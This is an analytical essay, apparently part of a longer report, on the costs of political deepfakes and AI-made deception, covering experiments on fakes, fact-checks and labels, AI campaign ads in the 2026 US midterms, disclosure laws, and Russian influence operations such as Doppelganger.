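In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic leaked recording of a political conversation as AI-made. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% accepted his claim. Many commenters thought that AI could not yet produce the recording's insider jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others cited Ardol's reputation.

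A fake recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, drew a similar response in March 2024, and 82.1% of 106 popular comments expressed distrust. Commenters mostly attacked the person who posted it, and few mentioned AI. People seem to have judged both recordings largely by what they already thought of those involved. The most-liked comments are a poor sample of the public, so we cannot tell from Mohamed's figures whether Ardol kept his supporters.

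In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that President Trump had said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-made, after his team had indicated it was real. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-made political video, cites the case. Trump's claim concerned one identifiable clip, so anyone could compare it with what his team had said.

Emmanuel Macron's complaint in October 2026 was harder to check. Four days after riots in France, he accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the riots but did not specify which images, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). He may well have been right about some of them, but nobody can refute a charge against unspecified images, and such a charge can cast doubt on genuine footage of the riots.

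### The satire defence

Someone who cannot deny making a fake can still deny intending to deceive, by saying that it was a joke nobody was supposed to believe. A home audience that accepts this satire defence has little reason to punish anyone.

The defence that a deepfake was only a joke is often true. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* reports that researchers who analysed a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University concluded that most were not meant to mislead. Some mocked politicians with absurd humour, and many tried to improve a candidate's reputation. Because honest jokes are common, someone who meant to deceive can plausibly claim to have been joking, much as the existence of real deepfakes makes it more plausible to dismiss genuine footage as fake.

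Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so, with an exception for "evidently artistic or satirical content", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The word "evidently" suggests that the test is how the material looks to a viewer. Someone who shares a realistic video and calls it a joke only after reporters ask would probably fail that test. Cuomo's labelled Halloween video of a fake Mamdani would have a better chance of passing.

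The defence also makes the doubtful assumption that a fake does no harm if nobody believes it. People can post death threats under a fake picture of Frans Timmermans in handcuffs without believing that the police have arrested him.

### Fakes that viewers doubted

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. In 2021 they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and questioned them three times within a week. Some watched a genuine political address, and others watched a manipulated one in which Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the Capitol rioters or the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an anti-immigrant speech.

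Participants in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine videos, yet they thought worse of Pelosi and Buma after watching the fakes. Petrova (2026) reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand, because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. A second viewing lowered Americans' ratings further without making the video more believable.

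Some participants also read a point-by-point fact-check right after the video. It lowered their belief in the footage further but did not repair the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning shown beforehand had almost no effect. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, with or without a correction.

Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports a related effect in three smaller experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and many still relied on the confession when they judged guilt, despite a warning that the video was fake.

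One explanation is that rating a video as credible and being influenced by it are separate processes. *Beyond Credibility* argues this, noting that even fiction can shape people's beliefs. A viewer may reject the claim that Buma gave the speech and still form an unpleasant association with him.

### When a fact-check repairs the damage

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a more hopeful result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal made participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward an innocent politician less favorable. Videos made with simple editing did as much harm as those made with AI. A journalistic fact-check then substantially reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

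The plausibility of the fakes may explain much of the disagreement. Hameleers and colleagues showed politicians saying things that contradicted everything the public knew about them, and most viewers were suspicious from the start. Those viewers had little to learn from a fact-check, so whatever damage occurred did not depend on belief. An allegation of corruption is easier to believe. If viewers think less of a politician because they believe the allegation, a fact-check that changes their belief should also restore their opinion. Neither team tested this explanation, but a good test would be an experiment that pairs plausible and implausible fakes with the same fact-check.

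Text did no such damage in Dan's experiment, but other researchers have found smaller differences between text and video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested deepfakes made with a professional actor on 5,750 participants, who found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, a student with no special training made fakes of Irish politicians that reduced willingness to vote for them among 443 participants, but the videos did not consistently do more harm than plain text. Barari and colleagues measured credibility, not reputational damage, so their result does not contradict Dan's, but the Irish result is harder to reconcile with it.

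### What a label changes

Laws that regulate AI-made material often rely on labels, which are weaker than fact-checks because viewers learn from a label only that a machine produced the material, which may still be true. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that knowledge affects persuasion.

In July 2024, researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. A third group saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

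The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but support rose about as much among everyone who saw the label as among people who did not. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the persuasion. It also did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

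*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had only limited effects beyond that. The result from Gallegos and colleagues may not carry over to political fakes. They corrected factual errors in their messages, so participants had no falsehood to reject, and they chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. The result applies best to an influence operation that mass-produces ordinary arguments. Labelling those arguments as AI-made would probably leave most of their effect intact.

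### Belief and gain in the formula

False denials lower *b*, though perhaps not by enough to protect an actor with much to lose. The invented listed company described earlier had a *b* of 0.9 and an expected cost of $10.8 million. If a false denial reduced belief in the same proportion as in the last experiment by Schiff and colleagues, from 44% to 36%, *b* would fall to about 0.74 and the expected cost to $8.8 million. That is still more than the $2 million gain from the misuse, so the company would hold back. The misuse would be profitable only if *b* fell below about 0.17.

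The evidence on corrections concerns the other side of the comparison. So far the gain, *G*, has been a fixed amount that the actor keeps whatever happens. Let *c* be the share of it that disappears once the misuse comes to light. The misuse then fails to pay when

**d × a × b × L > G × (1 − d × c)**

The right side does not include *a*, because a journalist can show that a video is fake without knowing who made it. Correction is therefore useful against people nobody can identify.

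The anonymous individual from the same example has a 2% chance of being named, a possible loss of $100,000 and a gain of $5,000, which is assumed to depend on viewers staying persuaded. With no correction (*c* = 0), the expected cost would be only $1,800 even if detection were certain, so the misuse would always pay. If exposure wiped out the whole gain (*c* = 1), the misuse would stop paying once the chance of detection passed about 74%. Even with certain detection, *c* would have to exceed 0.64 for the misuse to stop paying. A label that removed a fifth of the effect would fall far short of that, while the fact-checks in Dan's experiment might be enough.

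Outside an experiment, many people who see a fake never see the correction. A fact-check that undid all the harm among the people it reached, but reached only 30% of viewers, would give a *c* of about 0.3. For some kinds of misuse, *c* is close to zero however good the correction is. A fraudster who gets money by cloning the voice of a victim's relative still has it after the victim learns the truth, and a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

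The gain from a fake also depends on when it is released. The damage that Hameleers and colleagues measured mostly faded within a week, so a fake released two months before an election may have little effect by election day unless the campaign keeps repeating it. A fake released in the final days leaves little time for the damage to fade or for a fact-check to reach voters, and any punishment that depends on public opinion would come after the vote.

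## Whether voters punish campaigns that deceive with AI

In the formula for expected reputational cost, a campaign's loss *L* means votes, donations and volunteers' time. A campaign can lose none of these even if voters see a correction before the election and believe it. Voters tell pollsters that they object strongly to AI deception, but there is much less evidence that they withdraw their support because of it.

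### What voters object to

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) ran three studies of more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

They first surveyed 1,199 people, using quotas to match the US electorate. The survey described fifteen ways campaigns use AI: five to deceive voters, five to reach them (such as testing messages) and five to run the campaign itself. Each respondent rated nine of these uses on seven-point scales. The table gives the share of ratings above the midpoint for some of the uses.

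| Use of AI | Worried by it | Sees a violation of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Deepfakes that promote the campaign's own candidate | 72% | 69% |
| Deceptive robocalls | 69% | 64% |
| Optimising advertisements | 64% | 58% |
| Writing | 63% | 55% |
| Transcription | 54% | 53% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |

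Deception was the least popular category, with an average of 67% of respondents seeing a violation of norms across its five examples, compared with 57% for reaching voters and 55% for running the campaign. The gap is smaller than strong feelings about deepfakes might suggest. More than half objected even to transcription, which deceives nobody, so much of the disapproval seems to be of AI in politics rather than of lying.

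An October 2026 poll of likely voters on AI in campaigns, by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body, shows a similar pattern. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that 95% called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But 84% also objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate, who would presumably have agreed to it.

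### No penalty for the party

Jungherr and colleagues then tested whether disapproval has other effects. In June 2024 they randomly divided 1,985 people into four groups. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive, another about using it to reach voters, and a third about using it to run their operations. The control group read nothing. Those who read about deception were the most worried and the most likely to see a violation of norms. But reading about deception had no significant effect on how people rated the parties or the fairness of elections.

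A few days later the researchers looked directly for a penalty in a study of 4,451 people: 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others read about such uses by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Democrats and Republicans both saw more of a violation of norms when they read about their own party's conduct, but neither group lowered its rating of its own party. Independents did not significantly change their ratings of either party.

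A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference. Jungherr and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out any effect above a chosen size. The tests indicated that no group's ratings had shifted substantially. They do not rule out a small loss, which could still matter in a race decided by half a point.

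Jungherr and colleagues had expected a penalty, at least from opponents and independents, but thought a party's own supporters would excuse it through motivated reasoning, the tendency to discount information that reflects badly on one's own side. Motivated reasoning only partly explains the supporters' behaviour, since they did recognise the conduct as wrong. They may have cared more about which party governs. It doesn't explain the independents' behaviour, since they have no side to protect. Perhaps they already assumed that both parties cheat and so learned little from the report. Opponents may already have given the party the lowest rating they could.

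If *L* is close to zero, a campaign would have no reputational reason to stop, even if it were certain that it would be detected and named and that voters would believe the accusation.

The experiment's limits make this conclusion less secure than it sounds. Participants read a short text once, whereas a real scandal comes with pictures, repeated coverage and arguments with friends. All were American, and strong partisan loyalty may protect parties more in the United States than elsewhere. The fieldwork took place two years before AI advertising became common. Most importantly, the text accused candidates but participants rated parties, and a voter can turn against one dishonest candidate without thinking any worse of the party.

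### Where the disapproval went

Reading about deception did change what people wanted governments to do. In the experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who had read about deceptive campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. With about 500 people in each group, the increase is between 3 and 15 percentage points by a rough calculation. Participants who read about deception also reported feeling less control over their own lives.

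The larger experiment found the same shift, with support for a ban rising significantly among Democrats whichever party the text accused. A deceptive campaign therefore keeps the whole gain, while the public directs part of its anger at AI developers and campaigns that use AI honestly. Economists call such harm to others an externality. A party that expects its rival to deceive anyway has even less reason to protect AI's reputation.

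Anger of this kind could eventually lead to legislation that affects campaigns. Jungherr and colleagues are cautious about this, noting that American public concern about gun control has long coexisted with legislative inaction.

### An experiment in which candidates did lose support

In 2024, researchers at New York University put AI labels on political ads for fictional candidates. Brennen, one of the researchers, told Marketplace (2024) that the labels hurt candidates who used generative AI. Viewers thought less of candidates whose ads were labelled if those candidates were nonpartisan or from the viewer's own party, but not necessarily if they were from the other party. The effects were small, partly because many viewers didn't notice the label.

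The NYU experiment and the one by Jungherr and colleagues measured different things, so their results need not conflict. The NYU participants judged an unfamiliar candidate after seeing a labeled ad. Participants in the Jungherr experiment judged a party they already knew well, after reading about something its candidates had done.

New information changes an opinion less when the opinion is already based on a lot of information. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter's rating of a party or candidate, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the average score of everything the voter has heard about them, and that an AI deception counts as one item with a score of 20. A voter who rates an established party 60 on the basis of fifty items would lower the rating to (50 × 60 + 20) / 51, or about 59. If the voter had rated an unknown candidate 60 on the basis of only three items, the rating would fall to (3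 × 60 + 20) / 4, or 50.

The penalty should therefore be largest for candidates with little public record, and in contests where voters can switch candidates without crossing party lines, such as primaries and nonpartisan local races. In a general election, a Republican who dislikes a Republican candidate's deepfake has to vote for a Democrat, abstain, or vote for the candidate anyway.

The 2026 Texas primaries do not support the prediction very well. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that candidates were using AI to mock opponents and dramatise attacks, although their voters could easily have chosen someone else from the same party. But these were mostly well-known politicians in expensive races, so the case is weak evidence about newcomers.

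The NYU result also shows a penalty for disclosing AI use, because a label lowers the rating of the candidate who attaches it. A candidate who leaves the label off loses nothing unless someone notices. The experiment did not test whether voters would punish a candidate more severely for being caught hiding AI use.

### What consultants say

Some of the consultants who make campaign ads worry that voters will punish deception. The operatives who warned Axios in April 2026 about a backlash against deceptive ads also worried that voters would dismiss the ads as "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced material. They thought most voters could now tell what was real.

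These worries would restrain different kinds of ad. Fear of looking dishonest discourages deception, however well made, while fear of looking shoddy discourages anything visibly machine-made, including harmless animation. The second fear should fade as the tools improve, so a campaign that drops a clumsy deepfake because it looks bad may well run a convincing one the following year.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, described this caution similarly in Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. He said campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about ethics and about how their own base will react. This implies that campaigns pay most attention to their home audience, the voters least likely to leave them.

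Campaigns show little sign of caution in using AI behind the scenes. The AAPC's 2026 survey found that 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% the year before, and nearly half used them several times a day. Greenwood lists drafting scripts, recording voiceovers, analysing data and writing fundraising emails among the common uses. In the 2024 survey, more than half the public regarded AI writing in campaigns as a violation of norms, but voters rarely find out who or what drafted an email, so their objection does campaigns almost no harm.

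Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy, summed up its foundation's poll as "Don't use AI to deceive me or dupe me or other people". Consultants have an interest in appearing to agree, since a reputation for deception would invite regulation of their trade. How they spent their clients' money in 2026 is better evidence of how they expected voters to react.

### What campaigns did in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project counted political ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI and estimated the spending on them. It published its first count in May 2026.

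| Count | Ads | Spending | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads from the Democratic side | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7m | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80m | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Through 11 October | 220 | $137m | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a final total of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credits the figures to Poynter, a journalism institute, so they may not be strictly comparable with the earlier counts.

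All of these figures are too low. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) said its staff looked for ads with a disclaimer, ads that news media had reported and obvious deepfakes. Michael Franz, another co-director, said they could catch an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but missed subtler uses. The project's coders had only just started work on the ads in May, so part of the later growth reflects a more thorough search.

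The counts include harmless uses, such as an AI-made handshake in place of stock footage, but some of the most prominent ads were clearly meant to attribute made-up statements to an opponent. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity in which Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children. The ad received millions of views.

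A singing parody is easier to defend as satire than the monologue, but both sponsors published under their own names or that of a known group. They did not expect to stay anonymous, so they must have thought that being identified would hurt them less than the ad would help.

The share of ads with a disclaimer fell as the project counted more ads. About 51 of the 164 ads counted by September carried one, compared with about 59 of the 220 counted by October. Of the 56 ads added in between, only eight or nine seem to have had one. The May share was probably too high because the researchers had found some of those ads by searching for disclaimers, but that does not explain the fall from September to October as easily.

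Campaigns also spent more on the unlabelled ads. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project found that 69% of ads had no disclaimer and that these ads accounted for 78% of spending. That works out at roughly $550,000 for each unlabelled ad and $350,000 for each labelled one. Campaigns may have spent the most on ads that they did not want to label, or the states with the most expensive races may have had weaker rules.

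Campaigns may still have shown restraint. The $19.7 million in May was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and gubernatorial races by then, and the researchers found no recognisable use of AI in most ads. But any penalty campaigns feared was too small to stop the use of AI from growing rapidly.

### Why one party used AI so much more

Republicans accounted for 81% of the AI ads and 88% of the spending through 11 October, according to Rogelberg, which suggests that any voter penalty does not restrain both parties equally. One explanation is that Democrats fear their voters' reaction more. Ridout argued similarly that Republican voters are likelier to react neutrally or favourably to an AI ad because Republican leaders have supported building AI infrastructure.

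Polling offers only modest support. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a survey in which 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% called it mostly bad, making them somewhat less sceptical than Americans in general but hardly enthusiastic. Ridout's comments appeared beside a Gallup poll in which 63% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their area. Because that question concerns land and electricity as much as AI, the result shows at most that the party's leaders have not won over their voters.

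In June 2024, 39% of Republicans in Jungherr and colleagues' control group supported a ban on AI development, compared with 28% of Democrats. The samples were not representative, and opinion may have changed since, but Republican voters were not obviously more comfortable with AI than Democrats before Republican campaigns began to use it so heavily.

Other explanations do not depend on a difference in voters. More Republican than Democratic consultants told the AAPC that they used AI daily, so the Republicans may have had the tools at hand. Republicans also told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than conventional ones. And Republican candidates could point to precedents from the top of their party, as Mike Collins did when he defended his deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff. When admired people break a norm without consequence, the norm weakens, and candidates further down the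 ballot have less reason to expect punishment.

### What happened on election day

Talarico won his Senate race. A photo caption in Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. Republicans, who had bought most of the AI ads, suffered what the article describes as bruising losses.

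Paxton's loss in Texas does not show that voters punished him for the AI ads, because an election result combines everything voters care about, including the economy, the president and the candidates themselves. Without the ads, he might have lost by more or by less. Before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect was still unknown. To measure a penalty, researchers would need to do something like buy ads in a random selection of similar areas and compare how the sponsor's own support changed between areas with and without the ads.

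If Javaid's headline is right and the ads did not sway voters, then the gain from the misuse was small too, and even slight damage to a campaign's reputation can outweigh a small gain. Campaigns that had learned that AI deception does nothing might drop it even without public disapproval. After the defeat, however, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try. People who believed that voters had punished them for deception would be unlikely to say that.

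An ad can also help its sponsor without persuading anyone. Ridout warned that candidates may spend more of their time fighting misinformation and less presenting their own platform. Talarico had to answer Paxton's ad in public, and told viewers that its makers were "lying about a candidate in this race". A correction does not restore that time, and it may not remove the dislike that Hameleers and colleagues found among viewers who doubted a fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, also expected campaign ads to have this effect.

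### Officials who post fakes openly

Governments have less need for secrecy than foreign operators do when their supporters enjoy the material. In September 2025 President Trump posted an AI-made video that put a sombrero and a false moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, and showed Chuck Schumer giving a speech he never gave. Jeffries called it racist, and Trump responded by posting another. In January 2026 a White House account published a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights lawyer, after her arrest over a protest in a church. The photograph had been altered to show her crying. When reporters pointed this out, a White House official said the memes would continue.

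In both cases the publisher was obvious, so exposure could reveal only that the pictures were false. The sombrero picture was plainly fake, but exposure mattered a good deal for the photograph of Levy Armstrong, because an ordinary viewer could take it for a real picture of a frightened suspect. The White House still lost nothing it appeared to value, because most of the people who objected were not people it depended on.

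The same office can face a penalty for what it posts. In February 2026 Trump's account shared a video that included the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes. The White House at first dismissed the criticism. Then Republicans, including Senator Tim Scott, objected, and the post was removed within a day. Officials blamed a staff member, and Trump declined to apologise. Democrats had condemned the sombrero video too, but this time some Republicans joined them.

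### Why some campaigns back down

Critics objected to racism as much as to fakery in three cases where someone withdrew AI material: Daniel Wong's, Andrew Cuomo's and that of the Obama video. Cuomo's ad showed invented criminals, including a Black shoplifter, endorsing Mamdani. A politician's own allies know they are expected to enforce norms against open racism, which are much older than norms about synthetic video. An ad that shows an opponent saying something invented but inoffensive breaks only the newer norms.

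Each of them also had someone else to blame. Wong's campaign pointed to a supporter, Cuomo's spokesperson called the posting an error, and the White House blamed an unnamed staff member. Retreating is easier when the candidate does not have to admit anything. Collins and the Senate Republicans had published their deepfakes as deliberate campaign products, so withdrawing them would have meant admitting a bad decision.

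The Dutch case also differs because the newspaper exposed both the fakes and the fact that the two PVV members of parliament had secretly run their Facebook page. Geert Wilders apologised within days of a general election.

The Dutch party system may also have made the threat of losing voters more credible. A Dutch voter who wants strict immigration policy but dislikes the PVV's methods can choose from several other right-wing parties, while an American who wants the same policy but dislikes Republican methods has only the Democrats as a realistic alternative. Jungherr and colleagues expect reactions to differ in multiparty and less polarised countries, but nobody has yet repeated their experiment in such a country.

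The PVV fell from 37 seats to 26 in the election of 29 October 2025, but it had also brought down its own governing coalition that June, so the effect of one Facebook page on the result would be hard to isolate. Wilders's apology is better evidence that he feared a backlash than that voters punished the party.

These are only a few famous cases, but they are consistent with the idea that politicians retreat when their own side objects and they have little to lose by retreating.

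### Disclosure laws and reputation

No federal rule in the United States requires a disclaimer on AI-made political ads. Greenwood reports that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, while FiftyPlusOne, using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, counts at least 29 that prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads. A 2025 Texas bill that would have required disclosure did not become law, so the state had no such requirement for Paxton's ad.

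Legal and reputational pressure push in opposite directions on the question of labels. The law penalises a missing label. Voters, if the NYU experiment is a good guide, slightly penalise a label that is present. A campaign that cares only about its interests will attach one when

**ℓ < q × F + h × H**

Here *ℓ* is the support a campaign loses by using the label, *q* is the chance that the authorities act on a missing label, and *F* is the penalty if they do. The chance that someone exposes the missing label is *h*, and the resulting loss of reputation is *H*.

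Suppose, using invented figures, that labeling an ad as AI-generated would lose a campaign support worth $10,000. If the campaign sees a 10% chance of being caught without the label and would lose $50,000 if it were, the expected reputational cost of concealment is $5,000, so it leaves the label off. A law that adds a 30% chance of a $20,000 fine raises the expected cost by $6,000, to $11,000. The campaign then labels the ad because of the law, even though reputation accounts for almost half of the expected cost.

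A disclaimer on an ad is poor evidence that its sponsor fears public opinion. The sponsor may only be obeying state law. Even where the law doesn't require a disclaimer, the sponsor may be running the same ad in a state that does, or following a broadcaster's rules. A missing disclaimer is ambiguous too. Most state laws cover only deceptive uses, according to Brennen, so an unlabelled ad with an AI-made sunset may be legal. The least popular option among respondents in the NYU experiment was to label only deceptive uses. They preferred either labels on every use of AI or a ban on deceptive ones.

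Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads that do not disclose AI use at all. That explanation is plausible, but the national totals cannot confirm it. A better test would compare the share of labelled ads in states with and without a disclosure requirement, before and after each law took effect, counting only ads of the kind the laws cover. If labels were equally common in both groups of states, something other than the laws would have to explain them.

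Enforcement complicates even that comparison, because the chance of a legal penalty depends partly on which party holds the office that would impose it. Scott Colom, a Democrat, withdrew ads after Mississippi's Republican attorney general warned that they might be illegal. In Texas, the attorney general was Paxton, whose own campaign had made the ad. A law that looks neutral may therefore restrain one side more than the other.

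## What exposure costs states and the operators they hire

An American campaign that deceives voters with AI could lose their votes, but a contractor that runs influence operations for a government has to satisfy only its client. Journalists, platforms and governments have repeatedly exposed two Russian operations, Doppelganger and Storm-1516. Leaked and hacked files from both operations show some of what the operators thought about being exposed.

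### Doppelganger, 2022 to 2024

In its best-known operation, the Social Design Agency worked with a partner company, Struktura, to build replicas of news websites such as Der Spiegel's and the Washington Post's. Each replica carried one planted story, and its other links led to the real outlet. Fake accounts then spread links to the replicas through comments and advertisements on social media. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, exposed the operation in September 2022 and named it Doppelganger.

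EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), which the group has kept updating, records the official response. Meta attributed the operation to the two companies in December 2022, and France's Viginum confirmed the attribution in June 2023. The EU sanctioned both companies that July, and the US followed in March 2024. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains and published an FBI affidavit about the agency. Later that month the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Delfi Estonia reported on about 3,000 internal files from an anonymous source. Britain imposed sanctions in October.

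The agency kept buying advertisements throughout. Quarterly estimates by CheckFirst imply that it paid Meta about $26,000 a month in late 2023, $29,000 a month in early 2024 and $32,000 a month from April to July, after the US sanctions. The estimates assume 2022 prices and cover only ads that researchers detected, so the increase may partly reflect better detection, but they show no sign that the agency cut its spending.

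Meta's moderation caused the agency more trouble than the sanctions did. Minutes of a June 2024 staff meeting describe political advertising in Germany as completely disabled, with "loopholes" left in France, Italy and Poland. Staff discussed running pictures of celebrities or cats and working out how much politics they could slip into an ad. CheckFirst knew of no Meta ban on political ads in those countries, so the staff had probably run into stricter filtering.

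The operators had also arranged their work so that removals did them little harm. According to EU DisinfoLab, they used each Facebook page for a single ad and then abandoned it. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the network as having run continuously since 2022.

Bavarian intelligence examined two of the operation's servers and counted 828,842 clicks from 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, or only about 104 clicks per campaign. A contractor with so few clicks needs some other way to convince a client that the money is well spent.

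### How exposure can become income

Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the first leak and concluded that press coverage had filled this gap (podcast interview, Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for Russia's presidential administration mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelganger in its first sentence. In some internal reports, the agency boasted of the coverage before giving any figures on what it had done.

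CheckFirst found that the agency's managers handed Doppelganger to its monitoring team in June 2023, and that by September the team was collecting foreign mentions of it for a report on the agency's achievements. Staff translated the clippings into Russian and sometimes translated the newspapers' logos as well. Rid could see no reason for this effort except to impress the agency's funders.

The agency also used fact-checks to measure its success and to argue for a larger project. In an undated internal note, it took Meta's count of misinformation posts in four European countries, then examined everything that one fact-checking organisation in each country had published from January to September 2023. It estimated how much of the debunked material was its own, declared success in France and Germany, and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain.

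Rid compared two Russian operations against the 2016 US election to explain why exposure can help an operator. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, stole and leaked Democratic emails, and could point to the headlines as proof of success. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory", ran fake accounts with unimpressive engagement figures, and would have had little to show anyone without exposure. Rid puts the Social Design Agency in the same position as the Internet Research Agency, and argues that Western fear of its work made it more effective.

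*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study from Lund University's Psychological Defence Research Institute, drew on more than 3,000 leaked documents. It similarly found that observers had overestimated Doppelganger's impact and that the agency had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its position.

There is strong evidence that the agency marketed its exposure to the Kremlin, but weaker evidence that the Kremlin paid more as a result. Many of the documents lack dates or addressees, and Rid inferred their purpose from their form. He also warned that the agency's claims are too careless to prove even what it did. Officials may have valued the agency for other reasons and ignored the clippings.

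### The leak of May 2026

A second set of files covers 2025 and plans for 2026. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes internal documents and chats between agency staff and officials of the presidential administration. Staff still collected press coverage, now including coverage of street vandalism. In September 2025, men working for Russian intelligence left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The internal report on the operation ends with a long list of French, English and Russian news articles. When saboteurs in Germany blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars and tried to make the Green Party look responsible, a participant in the chats sent an official a news story with the comment "Deutsche Welle is writing about us".

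In one leaked message, the writer argued that taking part in more influence campaigns around the world strengthens Russia's image as a global power. A state that thinks this way might itself welcome attention, so *L* in the formula for expected reputational cost could be negative, as it was for the invented contractor whose client liked publicity.

The same files contain elaborate plans to avoid blame, however. A proposal to desecrate a statue of Charles de Gaulle required the people carrying it out to believe they were working for a Ukrainian charity, because the planners expected the police to catch the vandals. Another document recommends abandoning openly pro-Russian messages. The planners wanted French viewers to blame Ukrainians, and early attribution to Russia would have spoiled the effect. They seem to have worried little about what Russians would think of them.

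AI appears as a minor tool in the first leak. Rid found only one reference to it, a June 2023 note telling staff to make memes with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. He thought the Justice Department had overplayed AI in its announcement. U.S. Cyber Command also described Doppelganger as using generative AI to create disinformation.

AI is much more prominent in the plans for 2026. Laine and colleagues describe a file of eight projects. One, "AI News", was meant to produce hundreds of videos for French audiences on six social networks. Another, an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany, already held more than 200,000 pages. For Bloomberg's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 leaked files and found plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets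 and false think tanks. The planners hoped to influence what AI chatbots tell people about politics as well as what people read.

Exposure threatens a project of this kind more than it threatens an advertisement. Once an AI developer knows that a reference site is Russian propaganda, it can drop the site from its training data and search results. The agency would still have its press clippings, but the site would no longer do what the client paid for.

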